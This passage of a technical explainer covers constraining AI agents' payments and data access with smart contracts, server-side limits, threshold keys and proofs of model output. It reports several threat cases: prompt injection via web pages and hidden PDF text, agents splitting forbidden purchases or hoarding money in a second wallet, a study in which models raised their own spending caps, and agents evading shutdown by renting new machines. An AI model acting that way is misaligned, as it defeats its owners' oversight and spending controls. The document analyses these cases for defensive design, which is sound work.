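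The company can also restrict payments to an allowlist, a fixed list of approved recipients. With five suppliers on the list, a daily cap of 100 dollars per recipient limits the agent's total spending to 500 dollars a day, provided that the agent's key cannot add names. An allowlist also makes theft less attractive, because an outside attacker gains nothing unless they control one of the approved recipients.

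### The worst-case loss

None of these rules limits the total loss if nobody intervenes. An attacker who controls the agent can take the full 100 dollars again every day until the company revokes the key. If *T* is the time in days from the takeover until the revocation takes effect on the chain, the most the attacker can take is

- 100 × (⌈*T*⌉ + 1) dollars under a calendar-day cap, and
- 100 × (⌊*T*⌋ + 1) dollars under a rolling 24-hour cap,

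where ⌈*T*⌉ means *T* rounded up and ⌊*T*⌋ means *T* rounded down. Suppose the attacker takes over at 6 p.m. on a Friday in London, in winter, and the company revokes the key at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The calendar-day cap starts afresh on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, so the attacker can spend four days' budgets. The rolling cap allows only three payments of 100 dollars, at 6 p.m. on Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

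| Limit on the agent | Most it can spend in the 63 hours |
|---|---|
| 100 dollars a day per recipient, any address | The whole balance |
| 100 dollars a day per recipient, five approved suppliers | 2,000 dollars |
| 100 dollars per calendar day in total | 400 dollars |
| 100 dollars in any 24 hours in total | 300 dollars |
| Allowance of 100 dollars without renewal | 100 dollars |

These figures assume that the account holds enough money, so the company can reduce the risk further by keeping only a week's budget in it. A session key with an expiry date also helps, because the attack ends when the key expires, even if nobody has noticed it.

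The table leaves out fees, which a cap on tokens does not cover. Each request specifies the highest fee its sender will pay, and one field holds extra gas for the bundler. An attacker who runs a bundler or works with one could submit requests with very high fees and drain the account's ether while the token total stays at zero. To prevent this, the developer can write the validation function to limit the fee fields. The company can also keep very little ether in the account, or use a paymaster, a contract that pays fees for other accounts and can set its own conditions.

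### A permitted payment for a bad purpose

With an overall cap, a rolling window, an allowlist and a limit on fees, the company can calculate in advance how much the agent can lose, but it cannot make the agent spend the money sensibly. Zhang and colleagues call this problem misuse under valid authorisation. The agent may buy $40 of useless data from an approved supplier because of hidden instructions on a web page. It may also pay the same invoice twice, or split a forbidden $300 purchase over three days. The account allows all these payments because each has a valid signature, an approved address and an amount within the limit.

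Some designs try to tie each payment more closely to what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues describe one by Acharya in which the user's approved conditions go on the chain as a proof, and the contract checks every payment against them. This would stop an agent from changing the recipient or the price after the user had agreed to a purchase. But the contract can enforce only conditions expressed as numbers, addresses or dates. An instruction such as "buy whatever data you need for the report" contains almost nothing that a contract could check.

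Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the aim should be to expand what people can safely delegate to agents, not to make agents as autonomous as possible. A spending cap fits this aim well if the company treats it as a limit on what it can lose to mistakes. The company should set the cap at 100 dollars a day because it can afford to lose that much, not because it expects the cap to make the agent's purchases good.

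### Payment without delivery

Even a sensible purchase can fail if the seller does not deliver. The x402 protocol shows why the contract cannot detect non-delivery. The protocol is named after the status code 402 "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anybody used.

An x402 purchase begins when the agent's software requests something from a server, such as market prices. The server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address. The software signs an authorisation to transfer exactly that amount and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. A facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas. The token contract verifies the signature and moves the money. The server is then supposed to send the market prices.

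Only the transfer happens on-chain, so a server that takes the money and returns an error message or outdated prices leaves the same record as an honest seller. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that developed x402, warns users that a successful payment authorisation does not guarantee usable data. If the connection breaks, the agent may not be able to tell whether it has paid. Coinbase advises developers to repeat the request under the same identification number, since a new number can place a second hold on the money.

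Researchers looking for abuse face the same lack of information. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) examined about 120 million x402-related transactions on the Base and Solana blockchains. It searched for patterns consistent with known risks but did not classify any transaction as a confirmed attack.

Escrow would let the buyer withhold payment until delivery, but somebody would have to decide whether the data were good enough. For a purchase of a few cents, that decision could easily cost more than the data. Card payments have a dispute procedure, but Visa points out that it was designed for people, who place one clear order at a time. When agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong.

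A plain x402 payment can also bypass the daily cap. The token contract acts directly on the signed authorisation, so the request never goes through the EntryPoint and the payment function with the cap never runs. For this reason, Nevermined, a company that builds payment software for agents, offers an extension that replaces the authorisation with an ERC-4337 request, which lets a smart account enforce daily or monthly spending limits. A company that uses plain x402 can instead give the agent a separate address and keep only a small balance there.

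### How much money is at stake

The sums that agents spend through x402 are still small. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon between May 2025 and September 2026, worth about 52.7 million dollars in total, or about 26 cents each. After removing payments from addresses to themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, Hodge was left with 25.62 million dollars of likely commerce.

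Much of that commerce probably involves no AI. A simple script that buys a weather forecast every hour leaves the same kind of record as an agent. Hodge applied two tests to estimate the agents' share. The permissive test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar, varied in amount and went through a facilitator. The strict test also required this pattern to continue for months. In addition, the payer had to appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. The tests attributed between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the 25.62 million dollars to agents, or roughly 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars. Hodge acknowledges that the true share may be higher, because an agent that always buys the same service at the same price would look like a script.

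The number of payments is an even weaker guide than their value. Ling and colleagues point out that a company that wants x402 to look popular can produce payments almost for free, since the facilitator covers the gas. Visa and the data company Artemis excluded the fake and test payments they could identify, and counted about 15.0 million dollars in 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but these totals give an average of almost 14 cents.

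The small size of these payments affects which limits are useful. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports, citing the analysis company Chainalysis, that more than 87 per cent of x402 payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. A cap of 50 dollars per payment would not stop any of these. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps buying the same ten-cent answer, a daily cap of 100 dollars would stop it after 1,000 purchases, but the cap per payment would let it continue until the account was empty.

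### Money the agent can reach by other routes

Payment companies are making it easier for agents to spend from accounts that the contract's cap does not cover. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a pilot system, Agent Pay for Machines, that supports payments by card, from a bank account or in dollar-pegged tokens. In a demonstration, an agent prepared an advertising campaign and made nine payments to two providers within a budget its user had approved. Mastercard's system has its own spending controls, but these are separate from the contract's cap. An agent with a limit of 100 dollars a day on a card and another of 100 dollars a day in a smart account can spend 200 dollars a day, unless somebody coordinates the two limits.

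The agent can also create a second wallet for itself. If the smart account has no allowlist, the agent can transfer 100 dollars a day to that wallet. After ten days it has 1,000 dollars that it can spend all at once, on anything, because the company's rules no longer apply to the money. The cap only limits how fast money leaves the smart account. An allowlist prevents these transfers, but it cannot stop the agent from earning money elsewhere. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for AI agents* describes wallets that let agents earn and trade as well as spend.

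### Limits in a contract and limits on a company's server

A user can set an AI agent's spending limit without a blockchain. *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 Coinbase introduced Agent Controls for customers whose AI agents trade through their Coinbase accounts. A customer can set a maximum for each trade and for all trades within 24 hours. A third control, "auto-stop", halts trading when the portfolio has lost more than a chosen percentage. Coinbase enforces these limits on its own servers. According to The Paypers, only the customer can change them, by logging in with a password and a second form of identification.

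Agent Controls apply the same logic as the smart account. Coinbase checks each order before it takes effect and refuses any that would exceed a limit, whatever the agent's reasons. The 24-hour limit is rolling, so an agent cannot spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. Coinbase's server can also convert trades in hundreds of assets into dollars at current prices, while a smart account would need an oracle for that.

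These limits have gaps, as contracts do. They do not apply when the agent closes a position, converts assets, or moves them between the customer's own portfolios. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a purchase at the market price can cost more than the limit. Auto-stop prevents new trades but does not sell anything, so a portfolio that has fallen by 5 per cent can keep falling. Payments through x402 follow separate rules, with a maximum of 5 USDC each and only to data providers that Coinbase has selected. If a customer tells the agent to spend no more than 1 dollar on research, the server does not enforce that instruction.

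The two kinds of limit differ mainly in whom the user has to trust. With Agent Controls, the customer relies on Coinbase to apply the limits correctly, protect its servers and not change the rules, and cannot inspect the code. But the customer already trusts Coinbase to hold the whole balance, so trusting it with the limit as well adds little risk.

With a smart account, no single company has to approve each payment, and anyone can read the code. But the user has to trust that the code of both the account and the EntryPoint is correct. Ethereum describes the EntryPoint as a central point of trust for all accounts that use the standard. The user also has to trust the token's issuer to keep it worth a dollar, and trust anyone who can replace the account's code. The standard's developers expect most accounts to allow such replacement.

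Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, released in February 2026, keep private keys in trusted hardware, away from the AI model, and let users cap spending per transaction and per session. If only the software guarding the key enforces a cap, and no smart account does, the blockchain will accept any payment with a valid signature, so someone who extracted the key could exceed the cap.

For a company that only wants to restrain its own agent, a spending limit on its server may work as well as a contract and be easier to use. A contract is more useful when outsiders need assurance. If the company promises customers that the agent will never spend more than 100 dollars of their money a day, they can read the rule on the chain and check whether the company can still change it. If the limit is on the company's own server, they have to trust the company.

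Both kinds of limit fail if the agent can approve changes to them. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI models tested raised their own spending cap at least once when they could reach the off-chain channel used to approve the change. A smart account has the same weakness if the owner's key is stored on the computer where the agent works. The company should therefore ensure that the cap can be raised only from a separate device that the agent cannot access.

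## Keys to data, models and computers

Datasets, AI models and servers exist outside the ledger, unlike tokens. A contract can control access to them only if the holder of the decryption key or the operator of the machine first checks the contract's records and acts accordingly.

A smart contract cannot hold the decryption key, because all its data are public. Designers therefore use the contract to record who may have access, while key holders outside the chain keep the key secret.

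Access has three stages. Permission is an entry in the contract, such as a rule that a certain address may read a file until Friday. Release happens when the key holders read that entry and hand over a key, decrypt a file or sign a message. Use is everything the recipient does afterwards. The contract fully controls permission, controls release only while the key holders follow the contract, and has no control over use.

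### Dividing a key among several holders

A single key holder could ignore the contract, so some systems divide the key into shares. Seal, an access service on the Sui blockchain, has a test version in which any three of five operators can together release a key, according to Sui's *Introducing the Decentralized Seal Key Server, Now live on Testnet*. Two dishonest operators cannot release a key, but three could do so without permission. If three stopped working, nobody could get a key.

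The usual method hides the secret *s* in a curve. For a threshold of three, the curve is *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *a* and *b* are random numbers, and holder number *i* receives the share *f*(*i*). Three points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the secret. Holders 1, 2 and 3 could compute it as

*s* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3).

If their shares are 10, 15 and 22, the secret is 30 − 45 + 22 = 7. Two shares are useless, because curves through two points can have any value at zero. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

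The holders can use the secret without assembling it. Each multiplies a label for the requested file by its share, and the requester combines the three results with the same weights of 3, −3 and 1. This gives the label multiplied by *s*, and this product is the key to that file. The labels are points on a special kind of curve where nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication, so the requester does not learn *s*.

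Lit Protocol, which supplies key management to blockchain developers, used a threshold scheme in its older networks. According to its *Encryption and Access Control*, a file's owner first sets a condition, such as ownership of a particular token by the reader's address. The owner's software combines hashes of the condition and the file into a label, encrypts the file under that label, and stores the result anywhere, even publicly. A reader then sends the label and the condition to Lit's nodes. Each node checks the condition on the blockchain and, if the reader meets it, signs the label with its key share. The reader's software combines the signatures into the decryption key.

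This arrangement is called token-gated access. The nodes check who owns the token only when someone requests a key. If a reader decrypts the file and then sells the token, the buyer can decrypt the file too, and the seller still has the decrypted copy.

### Lit Protocol's Vincent

Lit also built Vincent, a system that lets AI agents use people's accounts within limits. Blockworks' *Onchain AI agents move from demo to deployment* describes an early version in which Lit's nodes held shares of each wallet's private key inside trusted hardware and signed only after an on-chain policy check. Users could set spending caps, approved tokens and time windows.

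The chain held only a small part of this system. According to Lit Protocol's *Agent Wallet Overview*, which covers a related toolkit for agents, the contract stored the addresses of permitted agents and the identifiers of their tools and policies. Only the wallet's administrator could change these entries. The tools and policies were programs that ran off-chain, each identified by a hash of its code.

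Suppose the company's agent wants to pay a supplier 40 dollars from such a wallet. The agent signs in with its own key, and the nodes look up its address in the contract. They run the permitted payment tool, which calls the policy to compare 40 dollars with the limit. If the payment passes, the nodes jointly sign the transaction.

An off-chain policy can also cover several blockchains at once. Lit Protocol's *User Owned Guardrails for AI Agents* gives the example of a $100 daily limit across all tokens and chains. But if enough nodes signed a $500 payment from an ordinary wallet, by mistake or on purpose, no contract would revert it.

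In 2026 Lit replaced the group of nodes with a design called Chipotle, in which a single machine with trusted hardware handles each request. Lit Protocol explains that coordination between nodes had made every operation slower and more expensive. Lit Protocol's technical documentation describes the new procedure:

1. The agent's software sends an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), the code of a program, and the identifier of a wallet.
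2. The hardware hashes the API key and looks up the hash in a contract on the Base blockchain. The contract stores only the hash, so nobody can copy the API key from the chain.
3. If the contract allows this API key to run this program with this wallet, the hardware runs it and derives the wallet's private key from a master key when the program needs it. Otherwise it rejects the request.

Before the change, an attacker had to subvert several nodes, but now a single flaw in the hardware or the approved software could be enough. Lit Protocol acknowledges that the hardware's signed statement about its code does not prove the code is free of bugs.

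Customers can choose who may edit the permissions. In the simpler mode, Lit manages the owner's credential, and the hardware can change the contract's entries on the customer's behalf. In the stricter mode, the contract accepts changes only from the customer's own wallet, which might require signatures from three of five managers. A thief who steals the agent's API key in this mode can run the programs already approved for that key but cannot approve new ones.

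Vincent now relies less on the blockchain. According to its listing for OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, the private key stays on Vincent's server, which enforces the spending policies itself. Lit had earlier advertised Vincent with the words "No Private Keys on Servers". Users of the listed version have to trust the server's operator, much as Coinbase's customers do with Agent Controls.

Key holders can also stop operating, which leaves a permission on the blockchain but no one to act on it. Lit Protocol's *Sunsetting Lit V0 (Datil)* announced that the company would close its Datil network on 25 February 2026 and would not transfer the keys. It told users of one Vincent product to withdraw their money by then or risk losing access to it. Lit later postponed the closure, but its *Naga Network Sunset & Lit v3 Transition* set 1 April as the end of Datil's successor, Naga. Seven operators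 had generated Naga's shared key only on 17 December 2025, according to Lit's *Now Live*.

### A medical dataset for 24 hours

Suppose a hospital encrypts a file of 10,000 patient records and lets a research company's agent read it for 24 hours. The contract stores the agent's address and the expiry time. It is checked by five key holders, at least three of whom are needed to release the key. At hour 0 the agent fetches the key and decrypts the file. At hour 6 it sends the key to a second agent. At hour 10 the hospital discovers this and revokes the permission.

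The revocation may not reach all the key holders at once. Sui's *Using Seal* warns that changes take time to spread and that different key servers may see different versions of the chain. The agent can still obtain a key while at least three of the five holders see the old entry. With *n* holders and a threshold of *t*, the revocation takes full effect once *n* − *t* + 1 holders refuse, here three.

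| Action after the revocation | Does the revocation stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent requests the key again | Yes, once three holders refuse |
| The agent requests the key to another file under the same permission | Yes, once three holders refuse |
| The agent decrypts the file again with the key from hour 0 | No |
| The agent copies the decrypted records | No |
| The agent emails a summary of them | No |
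| The model repeats a diagnosis from its notes or from training on the records | No |
| The second agent uses the key it received | No, but the hospital can delete the encrypted file if it controls every copy |

The 24-hour limit has the same weakness as the revocation. It restricts when the agent can fetch the key, but a key it has already fetched still works at hour 25. Sui's *Security best practices and risk mitigations* states that revoking access on-chain cannot take back keys that users have already fetched. Even a well-behaved agent may keep using one, because Seal's software stores fetched keys to save time.

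An old key may also open new data. Seal's servers derive one fixed key for each label, and that key opens everything anyone encrypts under the label. If the hospital adds next month's records under the same label, the agent can use its old key to read any that it can download. Lit's older networks avoided this problem by including a hash of the file in the label, so each new file required a new key.

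The hospital can reduce its losses by dividing the records into 24 batches with separate keys and allowing the release of one key an hour, starting at hour 0. If it revokes access just before the release at hour 10, the agent has ten batches and never gets the other 14. This is like keeping only a small balance in a smart account. However, dividing the records is of little use if the agent needs them all at once.

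### Files and services

The hospital would have more control if it kept the records and answered questions about them. The agent might ask how many patients over 60 took a certain drug, and the hospital's server would check the contract before each answer. Basin and colleagues would call each question a controllable action, because the server can refuse it. After the revocation at hour 10, the agent keeps the answers it already has but receives no more.

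Answers can still reveal individual records. If the agent asks for the total days that 50 patients spent in hospital, and then for the same total for 49 of them, the difference is the length of the remaining patient's stay. The server therefore has to restrict which questions it answers as well as who may ask them.

*Keys in the Clouds* (2018) describes a key service, a server that keeps keys inside trusted hardware and uses them on request. Owners can lend a key for a set period or number of uses, and can inspect a record of every operation. This gives them close control over a signing key but much less over an encrypted file, because each signature needs a new request, whereas the borrower needs to decrypt the file only once.

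Chipotle can work either way. The sample code in Lit Protocol's *Encryption & Decryption* decrypts data inside the hardware and returns the full text to the caller. The hospital could instead approve only a program that decrypts the records and returns only their average. The agent would then never have the file, but the hospital would have to make sure the program does not let the agent extract single records.

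Access to a service is easier to control than access to a file, but whoever runs the server controls it. Zhang and colleagues describe services that wait until a payment appears on the blockchain before they answer a request. A service could check for a permission in the same way. But its operator can still serve an agent whose permission has ended, or turn away one whose permission is valid, and the chain records neither decision unless somebody reports it.

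### Model weights and rented computers

A developer who distributes an AI model as a file, rather than offering it as a service, might encrypt the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and have key holders release the key to anyone who owns a certain token. Once recipients have the key, they can run the model indefinitely, pass it on, or train it further to weaken its safety behaviour. The need for expensive hardware offers only modest protection. Allen and colleagues report that 16 Nvidia H100 chips can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

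If the developer runs the model on its own servers instead, customers send in text and receive answers. The server can check the contract before each answer, so a customer who loses permission at hour 10 can no longer use the model. A developer who wants to be able to withdraw access should therefore offer the model as a service and keep the weights. Customers still keep their earlier answers, however, and might use them to train another model to imitate the first.

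An agent also needs a computer to run on. Networks such as Akash, io.net and Theta let owners rent out their computers and collect the rent through a blockchain. A contract can hold the rent and stop paying it, but only the owner or the owner's software can shut down the agent's program. If the lease expires on the chain and neither shuts the program down, it keeps running. The owner can also shut it down before a paid lease ends, and the contract can then at most return the unspent rent.

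If one machine's owner cuts off an agent, the agent may be able to keep running by renting another machine, provided it has money and a copy of its files elsewhere. Prices are unlikely to prevent this. Allen and colleagues cite Akash's figure of 70 to 85 per cent average savings compared with Amazon's cloud service, but caution that slow connections between machines can cancel out the savings on some jobs. The survey lists agents that nobody can stop among the dangers of combining AI with blockchains, partly because they could move between machine owners.

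### Who is using the key

All these permissions apply to addresses or API keys. The hospital approved a particular agent, but the contract can verify only that somebody used the right key.

Theft is the simplest way to separate the two. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that OpenClaw kept all API keys in one unencrypted file. Security researchers found more than 800 malicious add-ons, roughly a fifth of the platform's registry, in a campaign that mainly targeted this file. Vincent's listing accepts the risk that another program might read the agent's stored API key, and relies on spending policies and quick revocation to limit the damage.

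An owner can also share a key willingly. This used to be dangerous, because anyone who knew the private key could empty the account. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, removed much of that danger with a working wallet that generates the key inside trusted hardware and never shows it to anyone, including the owner. For each request, the wallet evaluates a rule

Γ(*P*, *m*, *st*) → {0, 1},

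where *P* is the person asking, *m* is the message to sign, and *st* is the current state of affairs, such as the time or the records on a blockchain. The wallet signs only if the result is 1.

The research company could use such a wallet to rent out its access to the hospital's data. The wallet's rule would let a competitor sign requests for the dataset's key for one hour, but not transfer the company's tokens. The company could not interfere if the rule also barred it from signing conflicting messages. The hospital's contract would receive a valid signature from an approved address, and nothing on the chain would directly reveal the rental. The competitor could sublet its access by keeping its own login key in a second wallet of this kind.

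Austgen and colleagues show that this undermines many systems that treat an address as one person or company. Voters can sell the use of their voting keys, and people can rent out tokens meant to stay with one owner for life. An allowlist of approved addresses therefore can't ensure that only approved AI agents use them, because a developer could have a tested agent approved and then let an untested one sign with the same key.

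The paper recommends a countermeasure called "complete knowledge", a proof that a single party knows the private key directly and can use it without restrictions. If a contract requires this proof, renting a key from a stranger becomes risky, because the renter has no protection against the owner using the key at any time. The requirement does not stop people who trust each other from sharing a key. It also does not stop the approved agent from fetching the hospital's data and sending them to the competitor without sharing its key.

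## What a contract can check about a model's output

Some limits depend on an AI model's judgement as well as on numbers and addresses. Suppose the company lets its smart account make a payment of 300 dollars, far above the usual cap, if a second AI model, which the company's auditors have tested, has read the invoice and answered "approve". The contract can easily check that the answer is "approve", but it also needs evidence that the answer came from the tested model. Otherwise the agent could submit "approve" on its own.

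A contract cannot run a language model to check its output. The model reads and writes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word, and performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 260 trillion operations for 4,096 pieces (about 3,000 words). Even at one unit of gas per operation, that would use as much gas as 12 billion plain transfers of ether, and every validator would have to repeat the work.

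Allen and colleagues describe how a contract can act as an arbitrator. It stores a commitment to the model, someone runs the model off-chain and submits the answer, and the contract acts on the answer only if the evidence for it is sound. That evidence can be a signature from trusted hardware, the absence of a successful challenge, or a mathematical proof.

### A signature from the chip

With trusted hardware, the operator loads the reviewing model and the software that runs it into an isolated area of a chip, and the chip computes a hash of both. After the model reads the invoice and answers, the chip signs a statement containing the hash of the model and software, a hash of the invoice, and the answer. The contract verifies the signature, checks that the first hash matches its stored commitment, and releases the 300 dollars if the answer is "approve".

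This requires little extra computation from anyone. The contract does little more than verify a signature, and Allen and colleagues put the slowdown of a 70-billion-parameter model at close to zero.

However, the evidence is reliable only if the chip's secrets stay protected. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets and forge signed statements using software alone, which is the kind of attack these chips should withstand. Another attack, TEE.Fail, used a device attached to the connection between processor and memory. It worked because newer server chips encrypt identical data the same way, a shortcut that lets them protect terabytes of memory. A contract cannot distinguish a forged statement from a genuine one if both carry a valid signature.

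The method also requires particular chips. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that it does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium.

### Halving a dispute

An operator can avoid special hardware by putting up a deposit with the answer. The contract treats the answer as correct unless somebody challenges it within a set time. Anyone who has the model and the invoice can rerun the computation and, if the result differs, challenge the answer with a deposit of their own. The contract then has to settle the dispute without running the model.

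It does this by narrowing the dispute to a single step. Both parties keep a commitment to the contents of the computer's memory after every step. They agree on the contents at the start and disagree at the end, so at some step they must go from agreeing to disagreeing. Suppose the computation has 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion.

1. The contract requests both parties' commitments for the midpoint, step 2^39.
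2. If the commitments match, the search continues in the second half. If they differ, it continues in the first half.
3. The contract repeats this with the midpoint of the remaining half.

After *k* rounds, 2^(40 − *k*) steps remain, so 40 rounds leave one. The parties submit the few memory values this step uses, with evidence that the values match the last agreed commitment. The contract carries out the step, and the party with the wrong result loses its deposit.

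Larger computations need only a few more rounds. The reviewing model's 260 trillion operations are just under 2^48, so a dispute would take about 48 rounds. If the contract allows an hour per round, the dispute ends within two days.

Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions for Ethereum, rely on this method for ordinary programs. According to Allen and colleagues, it has not yet worked for AI models, probably because the commitments require too much computation. The parties arrange the hashes of their memory in a tree, and changing one value changes every hash between it and the top. With 2^35 values in memory, about 34 billion, each change requires 35 new hashes. Some newer systems commit only after large units of work, such as a whole matrix multiplication. The last disputed unit may then be too large for a contract to compute, and one of these systems, Verde, relies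 on referees who can compute it off-chain.

Disputes also require at least one honest person to rerun the model in time. That person needs the invoice and all the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot check the answers if the developer keeps the parameters secret. Even if nobody objects, the supplier is not paid until the challenge period ends.

### Why two honest computers can disagree

Halving a dispute exposes a liar only if honest computers get identical results, and AI chips often do not. They store each number with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

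AI chips split long sums among many units that work at the same time. The split can vary with the chip, the software, and the number of requests the chip is handling at once. The resulting differences in the total are usually tiny, but any difference produces a completely different hash. In a dispute, the contract would trace the disagreement to one addition, perform it in one order, and penalise the party that had used another order, even if both were honest.

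Small differences can also change the text itself. If the model rates two possible next words almost equally, rounding can change which one it picks, and everything after that word may differ. Even without tampering, one run might end in "approve" and another in "refer to a manager".

Developers can fix the order of all additions so that different chips produce the same digits, as Verde does. Allen and colleagues also describe TAO, which lets the chips work as usual and accepts any result within a measured tolerance for each operation. TAO settles disputed operations with mathematical bounds on rounding errors or by having a committee repeat them. The tolerance protects honest operators but also leaves dishonest ones some room to deviate.

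### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs neither special hardware nor a waiting period. The operator publishes a commitment Com(θ) to the model's parameters θ and a commitment Com(*x*) to the input *x*. It then computes the output *y* = *f*_θ(*x*) and a proof π. The contract runs a short program on the public values:

Verify(π, Com(θ), Com(*x*), *y*) → accept or reject.

If the program accepts the proof, then except with negligible probability the operator has parameters and an input that match the commitments and produce *y*. The operator can prove this without revealing the parameters or the input.

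A simple example shows how a short check can replace a long computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The verifier does not repeat the multiplication, but picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*.

For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, this test takes on the order of *n*² operations, compared with *n*³ for the usual multiplication. For example, if *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *r* = (2, 3), both sides equal (104, 236). If the operator had written 51 instead of 50, the right side would be (104, 239) and the test would fail.

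The operator must commit to *C* before learning *r*, or it could choose errors that cancel out. Proof systems therefore often derive the random numbers from a hash of the commitments. They apply related tests to committed tables, so the verifier never needs the whole model.

These tests require exact arithmetic, so developers usually convert the model to calculate only with whole numbers. This removes rounding disagreements between chips but changes the model slightly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On a standard text, the converted version chose the same most likely next piece of text as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Two newer Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics after conversion.

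Song objects that providers do not serve these converted models, so a proof may concern a model the customer never used. A provider can avoid this by serving the converted version. Solberg wrote software that does so, and when handling 32 requests at once, it generates text at 79 per cent of the speed of a common 8-bit version.

### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

Proofs for large models have become much faster within a year. *DiFR* (2025) cited a proving time of 803 seconds per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model with a system called zkLLM, and an estimate of 18 days for 2,000 pieces of text if each piece is proved separately. Solberg's system instead proves a whole text at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) measured zkLLM at 388.3 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model.

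The largest model in these tests, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token (a piece of text). Solberg reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, generates proofs for this model at about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. By default, however, each proof checks only one output token, the most likely next token after a 1,024-token text.

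| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, cited in *DiFR* | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass, plus 986 for commitments |
| zkLLM, measured by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388.3 seconds |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 pieces, 398 seconds for 16,384 |
| FlashProve, reported by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 pieces, in batches of 24 |

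The tests used different hardware and different amounts of text, so their times are only roughly comparable. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still considered such proofs several orders of magnitude too slow for the largest language models, but these times make that assessment out of date.

Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg needed 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it, and Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary service takes to read the same text. Solberg puts the price of proving at 6.4 cents for 4,096 pieces, which is negligible for a $300 invoice but slightly more than the average x402 payment that Jin and colleagues found on Base.

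For a contract, the size of the proof can matter more than the time it takes to produce. Solberg's proof for 4,096 pieces is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Every node would have to download and check it for a single answer. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 18.8 megabytes, but still far larger than an ordinary transaction. The proofs in *NanoZK* (2026) are only a few kilobytes per layer, but they are for models about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

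Developers can shrink a large proof by producing a second, shorter proof that the first one is valid. Solberg has built only parts of this stage. The existing proofs also leak information, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal the model's parameters. Solberg therefore recommends the system for auditors of open models, whose parameters are already public.

A contract that receives only the hash of a proof cannot check the proof before a payment goes through. Allen and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an agent used a model to decide whether to authorise a payment and then published the hash of a proof on the chain. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that nobody has replaced the proof.

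### Cheaper checks on samples

Some systems save time by checking only part of the computation. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the operator commits to all the intermediate values from the model's run. The verifier picks a random output value and traces one path back to the input, checking the arithmetic at each step. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the verification takes 12.44 milliseconds, while proving with zkLLM takes minutes. The method works well against an operator that secretly runs a cheaper model, but according to Allen and colleagues, protecting against one that invents the intermediate values is still a research problem.

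Song proves randomly selected blocks of the original computation, with a tolerance for rounding, so the provider does not have to convert the model. If an operator has falsified a share σ of the work, *k* random samples all miss the falsified part with probability

(1 − σ)^*k*.

At σ = 0.5 and *k* = 105, this is 2^−105. But the guarantee covers only operators who skip at least the chosen share of the work, so with Song's standard setting of one half, an operator could skip slightly less than half every time and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 105 to 691 for each part of the check. Song also excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee, although changing one sentence of a long reply can reverse its meaning.

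### What a valid proof leaves open

A sound proof establishes that a particular model gave a particular output for a particular input. The output may still be false, unlawful or harmful. For example, if the reviewing model approves a fraudulent invoice, the proof shows only that the model approved it.

The input may also cause a wrong output. Allen and colleagues describe a loan applicant who hides text in a PDF bank statement. A loan officer sees the true balance, but the model reads an inflated one and approves the loan. A proof would confirm that the bank's model approved the loan based on this file. Caldarelli (2025) points out in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that cryptography can prove that nobody altered data in transit, but not that the data were true.

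If a second model judges whether the output is harmful, a proof would show only that this model labelled the output "harmless", and the label could still be wrong.

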